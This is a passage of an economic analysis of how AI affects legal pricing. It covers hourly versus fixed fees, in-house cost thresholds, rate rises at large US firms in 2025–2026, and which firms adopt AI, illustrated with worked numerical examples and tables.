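A fixed fee doesn't depend on the hours worked, but American companies still pay for most of their legal work by the hour. Britain may be moving away from hourly billing faster. LawFuel's *UK Law Firms Are Finally Coming for the Billable Hour* (2026) describes a growing share of work on fixed or value-based fees, although hourly billing continues there too.

American firms and their clients each seem to be waiting for the other to change how legal work is priced. In Thomson Reuters' interviews, legal departments wanted their firms to propose new prices that took account of AI. The firms complained that clients convert any price into an hourly rate. Suppose a job that used to take ten hours at $600 an hour now takes five, and the firm offers to do it for a flat $4,500. The client would save $1,500. But a purchasing department that divides $4,500 by five hours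 gets $900 an hour, 50% more than the old rate, and may well refuse.

Few companies are pressing their law firms to pass on savings from AI. More than 80% of senior in-house lawyers don't require their outside firms to use AI, and most clients don't know whether or how their firms use it, which makes it hard to ask for a share of the savings. Some clients forbid AI on their work, which rules out any savings from it.

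Clients have been demanding discounts in 2026, though not obviously because of AI. Large firms have a standard rate (the list price), a worked rate (what the client negotiates) and a realised rate (what the firm collects). Standard rates rose 11.4% in the first quarter, according to a Wells Fargo survey (Above the Law, 2026). Clients responded by paying more slowly and pushing for deeper discounts (Daily Journal's *Large law firms post strong Q1 gains despite slower collections* (2026) covers the same survey). They would argue over a rise of that size even without AI.

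Above the Law reports that realised rates rose 7.3% in the first half of the year, down from 9% a year earlier. It attributes a little of the gap between standard and realised rates to discounts and most of it to work that firms have done but not yet been paid for. If clients eventually pay those bills, much of the apparent restraint in prices will disappear.

A fixed fee wouldn't guarantee a lower price either, because a firm that quotes $4,500 for five hours' work could quote $6,000 if it thought the client would pay. To get a lower price, the client needs another way to get the work done, such as its own legal department.

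### When a company does the work itself

Zhang and colleagues, whose model of people with a claim appeared in the last section, also model a company deciding whether to do a recurring kind of legal work in-house. An in-house team has a fixed yearly cost, F, for people, knowledge and supervision, plus a cost c for each unit of work. An outside firm charges p per unit. For q units a year, the company pays F + qc in-house and qp outside, so in-house work is cheaper when q is greater than F/(p − c).

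Suppose a company needs its supply contracts reviewed. An in-house team costs $300,000 a year plus $500 per contract, and a law firm charges $2,000 per contract, so the team is cheaper if the company has more than 200 contracts a year. If AI cuts the team's fixed cost to $200,000 and its cost per contract to $200, the threshold drops to 111. But if the law firm also uses AI and its price falls to $900, the threshold rises to 286, higher than before AI.

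| Contracts a year | Cheapest before AI | If AI cuts only in-house costs | If the outside price also falls to $900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Outside, $300,000 | In-house, $230,000 | Outside, $135,000 |
| 250 | In-house, $425,000 | In-house, $250,000 | Outside, $225,000 |
| 400 | In-house, $500,000 | In-house, $280,000 | In-house, $280,000 |

The company with 250 contracts had its own team before AI and would now do better to close it. Better AI can therefore move work in-house or to outside firms, depending on how much of their own savings the outside firms pass on. In this example, those firms would have to cut their price by 40%, to $1,200, just to bring the threshold back to 200.

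A client's threat to leave can also lower a price without any work moving. The company with 150 contracts could use AI to do them itself for $230,000, or $1,533 each, so its law firm can keep the work by cutting its price from $2,000 to just under $1,533. The firm has no reason to drop to $900 unless another firm offers that, even if its own costs have fallen much further. The company's AI would have saved it 23%, but the change would not appear in employment figures.

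With that caveat, the employment figures show no surge in in-house hiring. Among salaried lawyers at private employers, the share working outside the legal industry rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, but was only 29.0% in 2024. That is about three percentage points below the level implied by the 2010s trend and about two points above the level implied by the flatter 2016 to 2022 trend, so whether in-house hiring appears to have slowed or picked up depends on the starting year. Some of the earlier rise may not be real, because the census survey changed its industry codes in 2013, when the series jumped.

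Zhang and colleagues also compared 19 industries and found that those using more AI had not added in-house lawyers any faster. The industry figures cover AI use anywhere in a business, though, so they can include a retailer that uses AI to forecast sales but not in its legal department.

The data end in 2024, before Microsoft and Anthropic released their legal products in 2026. In the Harbor survey, most legal departments said they were keeping more work in-house, which they could have done without hiring if their existing lawyers were getting more done. Yet companies weren't buying less from law firms. Adjusted for legal prices, their spending on law firms was almost exactly on its earlier trend in 2023, 2.0% above it in 2024 and 5.5% above it in 2025.

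### Losing cheap work and charging more

A law firm's average hourly rate can rise when it loses work to cheaper rivals. Suppose a firm bills 100 hours of merger work at $1,200 an hour and 100 hours of routine contracts at $800, an average of $1,000. If half the contract work goes elsewhere, the firm's average rate rises to $1,067, though it hasn't raised any prices. Its revenue falls from $200,000 to $160,000.

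A firm may also raise its hourly rate when AI improves a cheaper competitor. Suppose a firm sells 100 hours to merger clients, who would pay up to $1,200 an hour, and 100 hours to contract clients, who would pay up to $900 before moving to a cheaper firm. Each hour costs the firm $300, and it charges everyone the same rate. It charges $900 because keeping both groups earns $120,000, while charging $1,200 and keeping only the merger clients would earn $90,000. If AI then makes the cheaper firm better, and contract clients will stay only at $700 or less, keeping both groups would earn $80,000. The firm would now earn more by keeping only the merger clients and charging them $1,200, a third more than before.

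Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this, but they assume without testing that the clients who leave are more sensitive to price than those who stay. They suggest this might be true because a client deciding whether to allow AI on a matter weighs a roughly fixed benefit against a risk that grows with the stakes. If AI would save $5,000 and the client sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that using it would lose everything at stake, the client should allow AI only on matters worth less than $5 million. Clients with the most at stake would then be the most likely both to stay with the famous firm and to forbid AI. The savings from AI would go mainly to clients with smaller matters, who would often get them from a different firm.

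In both examples, though, the expensive firm ends up earning less, and the same is true in the general model unless the whole market grows. So if the top firms' profits are rising, better rivals can't be the main cause.

### Revenue, hours and rates in 2025

Gross revenue at the Am Law 100 rose 13.0% in 2025. At the 50 of those firms in Thomson Reuters' sample, billable hours rose 0.1% and worked rates rose about 9%. These increases don't add up to 13% because they cover only those 50 firms, and because the revenue total includes foreign offices and fees that don't depend on hours.

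Bank surveys of law firms found the same pattern. In the first nine months of 2025, demand at more than 200 firms grew 1.9%, rates 9.6% and revenue 11.3%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds* (2025). Higher rates account for roughly five-sixths of the revenue growth. Revenue grew faster at larger firms, rising 13.3% at the top 50, 11.9% at the next 50 and 8.9% at the hundred after that, according to Wells Fargo figures in ABA Journal's *Revenue, billing rates and demand all up at law firms in 2025*.

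A change in the mix of work could explain flat hours and rising average rates, but probably not on this scale. To raise its average rate from $1,000 to $1,100 with the same prices and total hours, the example firm would have to replace 50 of its 200 hours, a quarter of its work, with merger work, and large firms don't change that fast. List prices also rose by an average of 9.6% (Global Legal Post's *US firms see revenue grow in 2025 driven by rising billing rates*), which losing routine contracts would not cause. Most of the rise in average rates therefore seems to come from firms charging more for the same work.

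In late 2025, midsize firms gained hours of work much faster than the largest firms, which charge far more. Thomson Reuters reports that clients paid less for an average hour of legal work in 2025 than in 2024, even though the average firm's worked rate rose 7.3%. If that is right, clients saved money by switching to cheaper firms.

Switching can't easily account for all of it. If clients had split their hours equally between firms charging $1,000 an hour and firms charging $600, and both rates rose 7.3%, the expensive firms' share of the hours would have to fall from 50% to about 36% for the average rate to stay level. But the expensive firms' hours didn't fall at all. Perhaps clients also used more junior lawyers or bought different kinds of work.

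These figures are not evidence that AI caused the switching. Companies were moving work to cheaper firms for years before ChatGPT, as Zhang and colleagues stress. They also checked whether firms had lost hours in the areas of law where AI models score best, out of nine they looked at. Patent and tax work, which AI does relatively well, had fewer billable hours in 2025 than in 2019. But most of the decline came by 2022, before lawyers had the tools, and the areas where AI scores well didn't lose significantly more hours afterwards. The scores come from a single benchmark, and deals and interest rates affect these hours far more than software has so far.

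### Which firms use AI most

The large firms that take in less per lawyer seem to have gone further with AI. Chambers sorted 64 firms into four tiers by how well their associates thought the firm had integrated AI, and Zhang and colleagues could match 41 of them to financial data. Firms in the top tier took in an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, against $1.61 million in the bottom tier.

Zhang and colleagues think firms whose clients could easily leave have the most reason to cut the cost of their work. That is plausible, but the relationship is weak (a correlation of 0.32), and the top-tier firms are also bigger, averaging about 2,000 lawyers compared with 1,400 in the bottom tier. A bigger firm can afford a bigger technology team regardless of how easily its clients could leave. The tiers also rest on associates' opinions, which don't show whether clients pay less. Kirkland, the highest-grossing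 firm and a heavy spender on AI, doesn't fit the pattern.

All 41 firms are large by any ordinary standard, so the finding doesn't extend to the midsize firms that clients were moving to. Those firms are increasing their technology spending more slowly than the giants:

| | Am Law 100 | Next hundred | Midsize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in worked rates, 2025 | 9.3% | about 7% | 6.0% |
| Rise in worked rates, first quarter of 2026 | 9.8% | about 7% | 5.3% |
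| Rise in technology and knowledge spending per lawyer, year to March 2026 | 8.4% | 8.0% | 6.2% |
| Rise in profit per lawyer, 2019 to 2025 | 53.7% | 39.0% | 25.5% |

The 2026 figures come from Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index* (2026), which describes the industry's use of AI as "additive rather than substitutive", meaning that firms have bought the technology and kept hiring.

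### Secure at the top, or left with what can't move

Record profits may mean that the top firms are safe, because clients with a lot at stake want a famous name and will pay almost anything for it. Or, as Roberts and Wilkins think, those firms may be losing the work that others can do and charging more for the rest. Such a firm could report excellent profits until rivals became able to do the remaining work too.

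The figures from 2026 favour the first reading so far. Large firms' revenue rose 12.4% in the first half of the year, their net income 17.5% and their hours 4.8%, according to LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026), which reports Wells Fargo's survey of more than 140 firms. The growth in hours is close to the fastest the bank has recorded, and firms that were shrinking towards their safest work shouldn't be adding hours that quickly.

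Clients' move to cheaper firms, the best evidence for the second reading, seems to have stalled. In the first quarter, demand grew more slowly at midsize firms than at the top 200, even though midsize firms were holding their rates down, perhaps to attract price-conscious clients. Miranda (2026), in *Q1 2026 LFFI analysis*, describes midsize firms struggling to cover historically high costs. Their productivity fell again in the second quarter while the largest firms' improved, according to Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026). PwC finds that Britain's top ten firms are also pulling away from the rest, and adds that disruptive competitors may be a "strategic blind spot" for large firms (Rose (2026), in *Top 10 march on but clouds on horizon for other big firms*).

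AI appears to be adding to the hours that large firms bill. LawFuel attributes a meaningful part of the new demand to companies building data centres and raising money for AI, work that takes many lawyers. If AI tools were already reducing clients' bills, associates' hours should fall first, because associates do most of the first drafts and first reads. In the second quarter of 2026, however, associates' hours grew solidly while equity partners' hours slipped. The tools might still be saving time on each job, since total hours would rise anyway if the number of jobs grew even faster.

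A boom is a poor time to find out which reading is right, because clients with urgent problems don't bargain hard. Forecasts of when the boom will end deserve little weight. In January Thomson Reuters expected demand to shrink by the middle of 2026, but by August demand was on course for its strongest year since 2021. When the last boom ended, after 2007, companies hired lawyers who had left the big firms and checked the firms' bills line by line. Annual rate rises fell from 5% or 6% to about 2% and stayed low for nearly a decade. In the next downturn, companies that have to cut their legal budgets could also have their own lawyers use AI for first drafts, which would make their threats to leave more believable than they were in 2009.
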